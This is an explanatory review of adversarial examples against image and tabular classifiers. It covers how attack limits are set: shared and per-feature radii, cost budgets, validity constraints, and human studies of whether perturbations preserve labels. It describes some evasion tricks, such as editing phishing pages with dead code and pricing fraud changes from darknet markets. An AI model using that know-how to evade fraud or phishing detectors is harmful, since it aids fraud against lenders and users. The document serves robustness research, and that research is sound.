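Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the inputs PGD altered broke the mined rules. They moved continuous features by 0.01 per round, so ten rounds correspond to a radius of 0.1 on those features. After ten rounds, nearly 60% of PGD's results were already invalid in the worst case, compared with 10% for an attack they designed that changes one feature at a time. Projecting PGD's results back onto valid inputs restored up to 34% of model accuracy. The researchers concluded that models in constrained domains are naturally harder to attack than image classifiers.

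Ben-Tov and colleagues challenged this on the same phishing dataset with the same type of rule. Their attack, CaFA, produced inputs that were both valid and misclassified in 87.6% of cases, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues had reported at most 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues credit CaFA's handling of different feature types and the small number of features it changes during projection.

The earlier figures support the view that weak attacks account for some of the apparent protection. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison, Sheatsley and colleagues' PGD produced valid inputs in 60% of cases, all of which fooled the model. The other 40% failed because the projection could not make them valid. Sheatsley and colleagues let the projection change at most two out of ten features, while Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed up to half. With that change and some tuning, ordinary PGD always produced valid inputs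 and succeeded in 67.1% of cases.

However, the rules in this contest were very permissive, because Sheatsley and colleagues chose the loosest version to model the least constrained attacker. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested that version on data from a bank's marketing campaign, where it accepted 99.1% of genuine rows but rejected only 7.9% of the rows they had deliberately corrupted. An attack that satisfies such rules may still produce many impossible inputs.

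As Ben-Tov and colleagues improved the denial constraints for the bank data, the success rate of the CaFA attack fell from about 78% to about 30%. Part of that drop may be artificial, because their preferred set of constraints also rejected nearly 12% of genuine rows and so probably blocked some feasible attacks. The evidence still suggests that accurate constraints can make a model considerably harder to fool, but a 30% success rate is far from safe, and a stronger attack might raise it.

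Constraints can also be added deliberately as a defence. Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 framework adds features that are complicated functions of existing ones, so an attacker has to keep them consistent. They found this as effective as training on attacked inputs. It may help less against a loan applicant, who changes the application rather than the feature vector, because the lender's software would calculate the extra features from the altered application and so keep them consistent automatically.

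### Valid numbers without a real object

Every constraint so far applies to feature space, the numbers that the model receives. A real attacker works in problem space, with objects such as web pages or loan applications, which software turns into features. If the constraints are correct, every real object produces a valid feature vector, but a vector that satisfies all the known constraints may not match any real object.

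One reason is that the list of constraints may be incomplete. Another is that the attacker may have no way to get from the original object to the new one. The loan applicant now has 6 open accounts out of 8. To reach the valid version, with 3 open out of 12, the applicant would have to open four new accounts and close seven. If a credit bureau supplies the numbers, the applicant can't simply type them in. *TabularBench* points out that a lender may also calculate some features internally, without the applicant knowing they exist.

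An attacker who knows the target feature values may still be unable to build an object that has them. Sheatsley and colleagues note that datasets for detecting network intrusions don't always include the original packets, which can make it impossible to reconstruct traffic from its features. Attacks that directly alter real objects avoid this difficulty, but they need a separate set of permitted operations for each kind of object, and testing each change takes more computing.

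Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the gap between the two spaces with 11 real phishing pages. They ran several attacks on each page's features, then tried to edit the page and its address by hand to match the result. The best versions of their attack worked on six of the 11 pages. Adding the mined constraints worked no better than changing as few features as possible. The mined constraints included obvious rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones about the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven pages are too few to show much about how often such attacks would work in general.

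The box can also exclude changes that are easy to make, as one of those pages shows. The attack required an address one character longer with one fewer digit, and the addition of a "mailto" function. Ben-Tov and colleagues put the function in a part of the code that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer recognised it as phishing. Under min-max scaling, adding the function changes a yes-or-no feature by 1, ten times the radius of 0.1.

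## Setting a limit or a price for each feature

Using a shared radius of 0.1 means treating the same normalised change as equally available to the attacker on every feature. For the loan applicant, changes of 6 years in age, 50,000 in income and 3 open accounts count as equivalent. The applicant could close three accounts in an afternoon, but raising a verified income to 80,000 would take a better job or a forged payslip, and the applicant cannot become six years older by the application date.

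Suppose the lender checks age, income and mortgage against documents, so the applicant can change only the two account features. With a radius of 0.1, these can add 0.10 and 0.05 to the score, raising it from −0.4 to −0.25, so the lender still refuses the loan. When the applicant could change all five features within the same radius, the score rose by 0.60 and the lender approved the loan.

### A separate radius for each feature

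The simplest alternative gives feature i its own radius εᵢ, with zero for anything out of reach:

−εᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every feature i

The permitted set is still a box, but its sides have different lengths. PGD needs only a different clipping limit for each feature, and the largest shift in a linear score becomes

ε₁|w₁| + ε₂|w₂| + … + εₙ|wₙ|

A separate limit for each feature suits a lender who knows which fields an applicant controls and roughly how much the applicant can change each one. Rescaling the features also makes the limits unequal in real units, but those limits then depend on the spread of the data, not on the attacker's abilities.

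Freezing features can sharply reduce the number of successful attacks, or fail to reduce it. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked neural networks with a shared radius of 0.1 on standardised features, repairing invalid inputs as the attack ran. They then froze the features they judged an attacker could not change and counted the valid inputs that changed the model's answer. On IEEE-CIS, a set of online card payments, the average count fell from 93.7 to 4.3. On loans from Lending Club, it rose from 2,071 to 2,832.

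Only 73% of the changed answers in the first Lending Club test came from valid inputs, which implies about 2,830 changed answers in total, almost exactly the later figure. Freezing features apparently kept the attack from breaking rules without reducing the number of answers it changed. That would explain the rise, since freezing can't give an attacker more options. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two models to the features each relies on. Borrowers control features that matter to the Lending Club model, whereas the payment model depends mostly on features that a fraudster can't change.

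They also depart from the loan example by assuming that a borrower can change income, which applicants report themselves, but not credit-bureau records. Either assumption could be right, depending on what the lender checks.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, set unequal limits without considering what the attacker controls. One method gives larger radii to features that correlate more strongly with the true label. A second uses the correlations between features. They trained networks on attacks made under each kind of limit, keeping the average L2 size of the changes about equal. Against an attack that edits malicious PDF files directly, a network trained with equal limits caught 87.4% of the altered files, and one trained with the second method caught 92.9%. This supports using unequal limits in training, but these were L2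 limits, and the second method doesn't set a separate radius for each feature.

### Quantile limits and one-way limits

A lender who knows the data better than the attacker can set each radius from the feature's distribution. Robust Intelligence's *RIME Adversarial*, the documentation for a testing tool, offers one L-infinity box based on a share of each feature's range and another based on quantiles. It describes the quantile setting q as a deviation from the 50th percentile in either direction. If Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the data lies, that suggests

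largest rise = Q(0.5 + q) − Q(0.5)
largest fall = Q(0.5) − Q(0.5 − q)

Suppose the lender's customers have a median income of 40,000, with 34,000 at the 40th percentile and 47,000 at the 60th. Setting q to 0.1 lets the applicant report between 24,000 and 37,000. A few very rich customers would hardly affect this range, so quantile limits are useful for skewed features.

Limits based on percentiles work badly for yes-or-no features, because they depend on how many customers have a 1 and not on how easily an applicant could lie about the feature. If 45% of customers have a 1, the median is 0 and the 60th percentile is 1, so the feature can flip from 0 to 1. If only 35% have a 1, both percentiles are 0 and the feature can't change.

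One-way limits allow a different change in each direction:

−lᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ hᵢ

Separate limits on increases and decreases suit features that are easier to change in one direction than the other. For example, a closed account stays on an applicant's record, so the total number of accounts can rise but not fall.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, used such limits to train detectors of spam links on Twitter. They rated the cost of increasing and of decreasing each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high, and gave each rating its own limit. A spammer can easily post fewer tweets, for instance, but posting far more attracts attention. They then used an exact search to find the lowest-cost successful attack on each model, weighting costs by the same ratings.

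| Limits during training | Accuracy | False positives | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Shared radius of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Shared radius of 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 or 0, by rating | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |

The detector trained with separate limits was about a third more expensive to attack than the one trained with a shared radius of 0.03, and it raised fewer false alarms at nearly the same accuracy. A shared radius of 0.1 made attacks more expensive still, but that detector flagged 12% of harmless links. The models with a shared radius were also trained with an older algorithm, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

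If a feature is so easy to raise that no upper limit makes sense, the developer can build the model so that raising it never helps. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Incer and colleagues that did this for malware detection, where adding a useless library to a program is easier than removing one it needs. The invented lender could do the same by not letting a larger total number of accounts improve the score.

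### Limiting how many features change

An L0 limit of k can be written as

number of features with dᵢ ≠ 0 ≤ k

The L0 norm, which counts how many features change, fits an attacker who needs a separate act of similar difficulty for each feature, such as forging a document. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that this norm represents attackers best outside images, because distances can't be compared across features with different types and meanings. They also argue that knowing which features an attacker can change is much more informative than knowing how far the attacker can move every feature.

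The second reason is convincing, but it supports a list of reachable features more than a count. If k is 1, the applicant may change any one feature, including age, by any amount. A lender who knows that the applicant controls only the account features should freeze the other three, whatever k is.

Limiting the attacker to a few features isn't much protection either. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that attacks succeeded about half the time when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features. An attacker who could choose the five would presumably succeed more often.

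### A budget for the whole attack

None of these limits captures the total effort of an attack. A cost budget does, by pricing each change and capping the sum:

c₁(x₁, x'₁) + c₂(x₂, x'₂) + … + cₙ(xₙ, x'ₙ) ≤ B

Here cᵢ is the price of changing feature i from its old value to its new one, and B is the maximum total price of the attacker's changes. A price can depend on the direction of the change. It can also be set for a switch between categories, where distance means little.

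Suppose closing an existing account costs the applicant 20 in time and fees, opening a new one and closing it again costs 70, and a forged payslip showing any income costs 2,000. Age and mortgage stay fixed. Closing an existing account raises the score by 1/30, and adding a closed account to the record raises it by 0.0125. The cheapest way to get the loan is to close all six open accounts, then open and close 17 more, which costs 1,310. With a budget of 1,000, the applicant can't get the loan.

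Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, set prices for card fraud after interviewing experts, on a scale where making every change to the full costs 100:

| Change | Price |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the transaction | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details kept | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

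A budget of 65 therefore allows changing the card, but a budget of 30 does not. The amount may range from 2% of the original to five times the original, at a price that grows with the logarithm of the factor. Melo and colleagues call the prices illustrative.

Melo and colleagues price the fraudster's actions rather than the model's input features. The detector uses about 250 calculated features, such as the number of payments by a card in the last 24 hours, and a new card resets many of them at once. Pricing each feature separately would count the price of that card many times. Melo and colleagues therefore apply the change to the original transaction and then update the calculated features, using estimates where an exact update would take too long.

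A lender can combine a total budget with a cap on each feature, but the caps may not restrain an attacker with a large budget. In the image experiments of *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacks never needed a looser cap on each number to keep 95% of their success when the total budget doubled, and in 10 of 18 comparisons they could keep it with a tighter cap.

### Cost instead of similarity

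Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) make the fullest case for budgets in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, arguing that for tabular data, the attacker's cost should replace similarity as the main limit. Their example is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as imperceptible. It may not matter, because a fraudster can also gain from an obvious change, and would probably profit more from getting $2,000 past the detector than $200.

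Kireev and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2005 and 2006, and write that researchers largely replaced it with norms after discovering adversarial examples in image models. They object to setting a separate radius for each feature because this ignores the total cost, and to counting changes because this treats cheap and expensive changes alike.

They also let the budget depend on the reward. If a successful attack gains g and the attacker wants a profit of at least τ, the most that the attacker will spend is

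B = g − τ

A fraudster who wants a $50 profit would spend up to $150 on a $200 transaction and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 one.

Kireev and colleagues tested this on three datasets, taking some of the prices from darknet markets. In the IEEE-CIS payment data, changing the device costs the attacker $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the type of card $20. In a set of about 300,000 home-loan applications, they let the attacker change 28 of 33 features. Applying on another weekday costs $0.10, getting a new phone number $10, temporarily transferring a car's ownership $100 and getting a fake diploma $1,000. Each extra dollar of income costs a dollar. The third dataset describes Twitter accounts, some of which are bots.

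Their attack repeatedly makes the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. With a budget of $10, 45% of attacks on the payments succeeded, averaged over three kinds of model. A new card costs more than $10, so at the listed prices these attackers could change only the device and the email domain, for $0.30 at most. Against one neural network, the average successful attack made a profit of $125.

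The home-loan profits, between $400,000 and $600,000 on average, are less informative because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the attacker's gain. This assumes that no successful applicant repays any of it.

Training on attacks within a budget protected the payment model against attackers who spent no more than that, but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 69% for a $10 budget and 66% for a $30 budget. Removing the three features that the attacker could change gave 68.5%, so the $30 defence was worse than removing them. On the Twitter data, removing the changeable features lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better defence. On the home loan data, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. A lender should probably try removing features first, since that doesn't require setting a price for each one.

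On the home loan data, training with a fixed budget did little against profit-seeking attackers, and at one setting it increased their profit. Training with budgets that depended on the reward worked better against these attackers, and about as well as fixed-budget training against attackers with a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend reward-dependent budgets when the defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

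The prices are the weak point of this approach. Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attacks at those costs also withstands the same attacks at higher ones. They are right, but a defender may not have a reliable lower bound, and a new tool could make an expensive change cheap. They acknowledge that their defences depend on strong assumptions about the attacker's costs, budget and rewards.

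### The case for one shared radius

An evaluator can apply a shared radius to an unfamiliar dataset without interviewing anyone or looking up the price of a stolen card. A shared radius is also useful to researchers who want to tailor the limits. For models with thousands of features, Chen and colleagues suggest an L-infinity limit as the default, with special limits for selected features.

Using one radius for every feature also makes results easy to compare. Nassiri and colleagues used the same five radii, from 0.05 to 0.5, for every model and both network-traffic datasets. With tailored limits, two teams could get different results on the same model because they set different limits on changes to a phone number.

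Researchers are likely to disagree about the limit or price for each feature. Erdemir and colleagues let the more important features change more, while Kireev and colleagues describe two attacks that change them less to escape notice. Zeng and colleagues let income change freely within the radius, but Kireev and colleagues charge the attacker a dollar for each dollar of change. If an evaluator wrongly freezes a feature that the attacker can change, the test will miss every attack that uses it. A shared radius avoids this mistake because it lets every feature change.

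Zeng and colleagues call their radius of 0.1 a "first-order robustness stress test" rather than a complete model of attack costs. They want future work to add budgets based on money and profit.

### When a shared radius is cautious

A shared radius lets the attacker change every feature, but it is a cautious choice only if the box contains every input the attacker can produce. If the attacker can produce even one input outside the box, the model's accuracy against that attacker may be lower than its robust accuracy over the box.

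Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four data points and two features. A decision rule trained with the same radius for both features classifies three of the four points correctly under any change within that radius. The realistic attacker can raise the first feature by more than the radius, though the second is harder to move. This attacker can make the rule misclassify another point, so the rule's robust accuracy against it is 50% rather than 75%. A rule trained with the attacker's actual limits gets all four points right.

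If the lender doesn't check incomes, the loan applicant can leave the box just as easily. Typing 97,000, which is enough to get the loan, is no harder than typing 80,000, the most the box allows. The 1,310 plan is also outside the box, because it lowers the number of open accounts by 0.2 and raises the total by 0.425. In the payment data, switching devices costs $0.10 but changes one-hot features by 1.

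Raising the shared radius until the box includes such changes loosens the limit on other features too much. A radius of 0.425 would include the 1,310 plan but also allow changes of 25.5 years in age and 212,500 in income. Including a switch of device requires a radius of 1, which under min-max scaling allows every input in the data's range.

A lender with a rough idea of prices can build a better box. If moving feature i costs pᵢ per normalised unit, an attacker with a budget of B can't move it further than

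εᵢ = B / pᵢ

A box with these radii contains every change the attacker can afford, so it is a conservative limit as long as the prices aren't too high. It also contains many changes the attacker can't afford, because it lets the attacker spend the whole budget on every feature at once.

For the applicant with a budget of 1,000, this box allows closing all six open accounts and adding 14 closed ones to the record. Income stays fixed because the payslip costs 2,000. The score rises by at most 0.375, which is too little to reverse the refusal, and the lender has proved this without searching through combinations of purchases. With a budget of 1,200, the box allows adding 17 closed accounts and contains an approved application, but that application would cost 1,310, more than the budget.

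## Whether the box preserves meaning

To measure robust accuracy, evaluators compare a model's answer on the altered input with the label of the original. This is fair only if that label is still correct for every input in the box. If a permitted change turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a model that answers "5" is right, but evaluators count its answer as an error.

Most uses of the box rely on a small radius in place of a semantic constraint, which would require the altered input to keep its true label. Validity constraints don't ensure this, because an altered input can be possible and still have a different true label. Under min-max scaling, for example, a radius of 0.1 lets the loan applicant's income rise from 30,000 to 80,000. That is a possible income, and somebody who earns it may well deserve the loan.

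### Handwritten digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the assumption on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. They looked for changes within a radius of 0.3 or 0.4 that would make people read a different digit. Their automated method didn't consult any model:

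1. For each of 100 test digits, take training images of a different digit that resembles it, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 of their 28 pixels, slant them and resize them, then pick the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move every pixel of the test digit towards that version, by no more than the radius.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

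At a radius of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of digits and the handmade changes on 26%. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%. Careless labelling can't explain these rates, since everybody gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

The brightness of the strokes may explain why a radius of 0.4 works so much better than 0.3. With ink at 1 and paper at 0, a radius of 0.4 lets an old stroke fade to 0.6 and a new one appear at 0.4, two-thirds as strong. At 0.3, the new stroke is less than half as strong. At 0.1, the old stroke is still at 0.9 and the new one only reaches 0.1, so these results probably don't carry over to that radius on this dataset.

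Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the digits that people had relabelled. The table compares each model's ordinary robust accuracy with the share of relabelled digits on which it gave the new label. Binary-ABS is a published defence.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
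| Trained on PGD attacks at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The samples are small because only relabelled digits count, but both defended models did worse than the undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, but this comparison used digits altered by 0.3 or more.

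A proof of robustness doesn't ensure that a model agrees with people about the changed images. One model was proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with people on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones. A model that always gave the original label would score about the same, since people had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

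### Too sensitive or not sensitive enough

Tramèr and colleagues' explanation starts from ε*, the size of the smallest change that alters an input's true label. If the radius is larger than ε*, the box contains an input with a different true label, and a model that gives one answer throughout the box gets that input wrong because it isn't sensitive enough. If the radius is smaller than ε*, every input in the box has the original label, but usually so do some inputs outside it. The model may misclassify those because it is too sensitive.

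Suppose people who earn more than 50,000 repay their loans and others don't, whatever their age. For the applicant on 30,000, ε* is just over 0.04 under min-max scaling. A model that is robust at a radius of 0.1 must make the same prediction for this applicant at 80,000 as at 30,000, and one of those predictions is wrong. Cutting the radius to 0.04 solves that problem, but the box then covers only 2.4 years of age either way, so a model could pass the test and still change its prediction when the applicant turns 33.

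The lender could set a small radius for income and a large one for age. Separate radii wouldn't work for a picture, because no pixel has a meaning of its own. Darkening the same patch might remove a stroke from one digit but not affect another.

A single radius avoids both faults only if every input with the same label is closer to the original than every input with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With that distance and one example of each class, a researcher could classify every new input correctly without the model, by assigning it to the class of the nearest example.

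A model that matched human judgement perfectly would have neither fault, so the argument doesn't show that every model must have one or the other. Such a model would still lose marks in a robustness test at any radius above ε*, because it would change its answer where people change theirs. The argument implies only that robustness at a fixed radius is not enough on its own to produce such a model.

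A model can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST digits being centred and straightened, which leaves few test images near the boundary between two digits.

They illustrate this with an artificial problem in which the sign of one feature, always 0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, always 1 or −1, has little to do with the label in general but nearly always matches it in the tidied data. A model that uses only the second feature scores almost perfectly on that data and withstands any change of up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true label without changing the model's prediction.

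Adding rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training made models agree with people more often, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended model. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved resistance to label-changing inputs while preserving ordinary robustness.

### Photographs at 0.1 and 8/255

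The most direct evidence on a radius of 0.1 comes from Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They used 100 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. They made two altered versions of each photograph using PGD at a radius of 0.1. After each step, they adjusted one version to look more like the original and the other to look less like it. They guided these adjustments with SSIM, a standard measure of the structural similarity between two images.

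They showed each of the three sets of images to a separate group of people, 99 in all, who chose from ten labels. People were right on 91% of the unaltered photographs, 79% of the versions adjusted to look similar and 36% of the versions adjusted to look different. Average confidence was 4.45 out of 5 on the unaltered photographs and 3.04 on the last set. Many images in that set had probably become hard to recognise without clearly showing something else. Either way, it makes little sense to mark a model wrong for not giving the original label.

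In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether perturbations within the usual radius of 8/255 leave the meaning of CIFAR-10 photographs intact, as most researchers had assumed for years. They ran AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images against their best model, which held the record at the time with a robust accuracy of 73.7%. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the model had got wrong.

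An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Removing the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90% on the attacked test set. They separately predicted, from how robust accuracy grows with computing power and data, that models would level off near the same figure. But the human estimate is based on three labellers from the research team, and it assumes they would have made no mistakes on the 7,371 images the model got right, which may overstate their accuracy. The labellers also mislabelled more than a tenth of the difficult images before any attack, so the attack didn't cause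 every error.

The model under attack seems to matter as much as the radius. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simplified problem mathematically and finds that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit features with little connection to the true label, whereas attacks on a robust classifier have to change the features that determine it. This fits the results from human viewers. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite an experiment with larger photographs, in which images made to fool a robust network were more likely to fool people as well.

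If so, a radius that was harmless when researchers tested weak models can become too large as the models improve. Fort suspected this after showing a lecture audience two successful attacks at 8/255 on a defence he had co-designed. The audience, choosing from a short list, mostly mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images are very weak evidence, but the larger study also suggests this.

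A visible change doesn't necessarily alter an image's meaning, since a viewer can notice some grain in a photograph of a horse and still see a horse. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people could tell an image had been altered over 80% of the time at a radius of 8/255, but did poorly at small radii.

### Outside the box, with the meaning intact

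The box also excludes many changes that people would consider unimportant. Shifting a picture by one pixel hardly affects how it looks, but wherever a dark area borders a bright one, some pixels change by nearly the whole range. Sharif and colleagues measured L-infinity distances of at least 0.87, where 1 is the maximum, between two CIFAR-10 photographs, of a dog and a horse, and copies that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. A radius large enough to include these two copies would also include almost every other picture.

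A slight colour shift can also take an image outside the box. Adding 30 grey levels to the red channel of a whole photograph tints it only slightly but exceeds a radius of 0.1. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) attacked classifiers by changing colours or textures with no fixed limit on the norm. Workers saw an altered image beside its original for three seconds and had to pick the real one. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

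Replacing the L-infinity norm with another simple measure doesn't solve the problem. In the behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), no pixel norm matched people's judgements of when two images were just noticeably different, and neither did SSIM or distances inside a neural network. SSIM has a maximum of 1, for identical images. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 for the rotated horse and its original, but 0.95 for two portraits with different people's faces.

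Robustness inside the box may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained to withstand changes of 4/255 to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 new pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, with one labelling a picture a lion, for example, and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

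Each of the four models agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. Exactly one of the two models could match each person's choice, so the average had to be 50%. But none of the four came close to the roughly 86% agreement expected of a model that saw pictures much as people do.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these models agreed with people more often. They don't regard this as a failure of robustness, because training inside small boxes gives a model no direct information about the rest of the space.

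### Five kinds of attacker

Whether this matters for security depends on what a real attacker has to preserve. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom an attacker might have and look for a realistic example of each.

| Freedom | What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Starts from a given input; nobody may be able to see the change | None found |
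| Content-preserving perturbation | Starts from a given input; the content must survive | Illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems genuine to a person | Innocent-sounding audio that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone by its face recognition |

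In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, and an automated system compares the stream with the original to shut it down. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice these changes but won't mind, because they want to watch the match. A defence against pixel changes of up to 8/255 covers almost none of these options.

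Dishonest loan applications could fall into different rows. The applicant with an income of 30,000 starts from a real application and has to remain the same person. A fraudster who invents an applicant only needs an input that doesn't look suspicious, and has no original from which to measure a radius.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most defences against small perturbations have addressed no real security problem. They found that well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a norm limit. When those papers mentioned a practical danger, an easier attack usually existed. For example, somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. If a model gets any ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker who can choose the input freely can submit one of those unchanged.

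They also tried a simple attack on Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which was then the best defence at a radius of 0.3. They left every pixel in or near the strokes alone and changed the background as much as they liked. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well and required no knowledge of the model. The median number of attempts before the classifier made a mistake was six.

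### The case for the box as a minimum test

In a footnote, Goodfellow, a co-author of that critique, disagrees with part of it. He defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later be relevant to security. He also objects to judging a defence by how many mistakes a model makes overall. For security, it matters whether an attacker can easily find a mistake and repeat it, and the fast gradient sign method finds mistakes very reliably in undefended models.

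He thinks developers should weight a model's accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect one. In an example that the paper reproduces, a defended model was less accurate without an attacker, so it was the better choice only if attackers of the tested kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

A stronger reason for keeping the box is that it supplies labels. The evaluator knows the original's label and applies it to every point in the box, so a computer can test millions of altered inputs without anyone having to look at them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that did without this shortcut. Attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. A defence could abstain, but a single confident mistake would defeat it, and the first to go 90 days without one would win the main prize.

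Because the pictures didn't have to resemble any labelled image, human judges had to look at every one, and an attack counted only if the judges all agreed. The organisers therefore capped submissions at ten a day per team. They also chose a task with only two very different classes, partly so that people could label any image reliably, but few practical tasks have classes that are so easy to tell apart.

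The box can serve as a minimum test for a freer attacker. A video pirate can change each pixel value in a frame by up to 8/255, and can make many larger changes too, so a detector that fails inside the box also fails against the pirate. A detector that passes may still fail when the pirate crops the frame. This reasoning holds only if the radius is small enough to keep the true label and the attacker can make every change in the box, which a loan applicant can't.

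The box is harder to defend as a training target. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the best methods essentially optimise the norm-limited test directly and don't seem to help against other attacks, although Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped in 2014 that a solution would generalise. Tramèr and colleagues' results with digits suggest that such training can even make a model worse at detecting real changes. A developer can reasonably use the box to find faults without trying to maximise the score.

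### Tables, where nobody looks at the input

Often nobody looks at tabular data directly, and when someone does, small normalised changes can be visible. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, ran the same one-step attack on a picture of a koala and on a patient's record from a diabetes dataset. The koala looked unchanged, but anyone comparing the original record with the altered one could see which numbers had changed.

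They propose seven properties to replace visual similarity. Three of them (leaving fixed features alone, staying within practical ranges and keeping related features consistent) are mostly validity constraints under another name. The other four have formulas:

- Proximity is the size of the perturbation in the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm.
- Sparsity is the number of features that changed.
- Sensitivity is the sum of the changes to numerical features, each divided by that feature's standard deviation. It penalises changes to features that vary little, and is the same as the L1 norm on standardised data.
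- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of the correlations between features.

For a perturbation d and a table V of the variances and covariances of the features, the Mahalanobis distance is √(dᵀV⁻¹d). With two features whose correlation is ρ, and changes of a and b standard deviations, it becomes

√((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²))

At the best corner of the box, the loan applicant's open accounts fall by 3, or 0.75 standard deviations, and total accounts rise by 4, or 0.67 standard deviations. If the correlation between these two features is 0.8, the Mahalanobis distance of this change is about 2.24. If open accounts rise by 3 instead, the distance is only 0.76. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity norm and change the same number of features, but only the first goes against the features' usual tendency to rise and fall together.

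The formula compares the altered row with the original rather than with the rest of the data, so it can show that a change is unusual without showing whether the resulting applicant is unusual. A change that makes a very odd record ordinary could still receive a high score.

He and colleagues measured five attacks on these properties and found a trade-off between success and imperceptibility. Results from 2025 support changing few features rather than relying on closeness alone. Changing few features helped to keep Ben-Tov and colleagues' altered phishing records valid, but staying close to the original input didn't stop a one-step attack from producing outliers.

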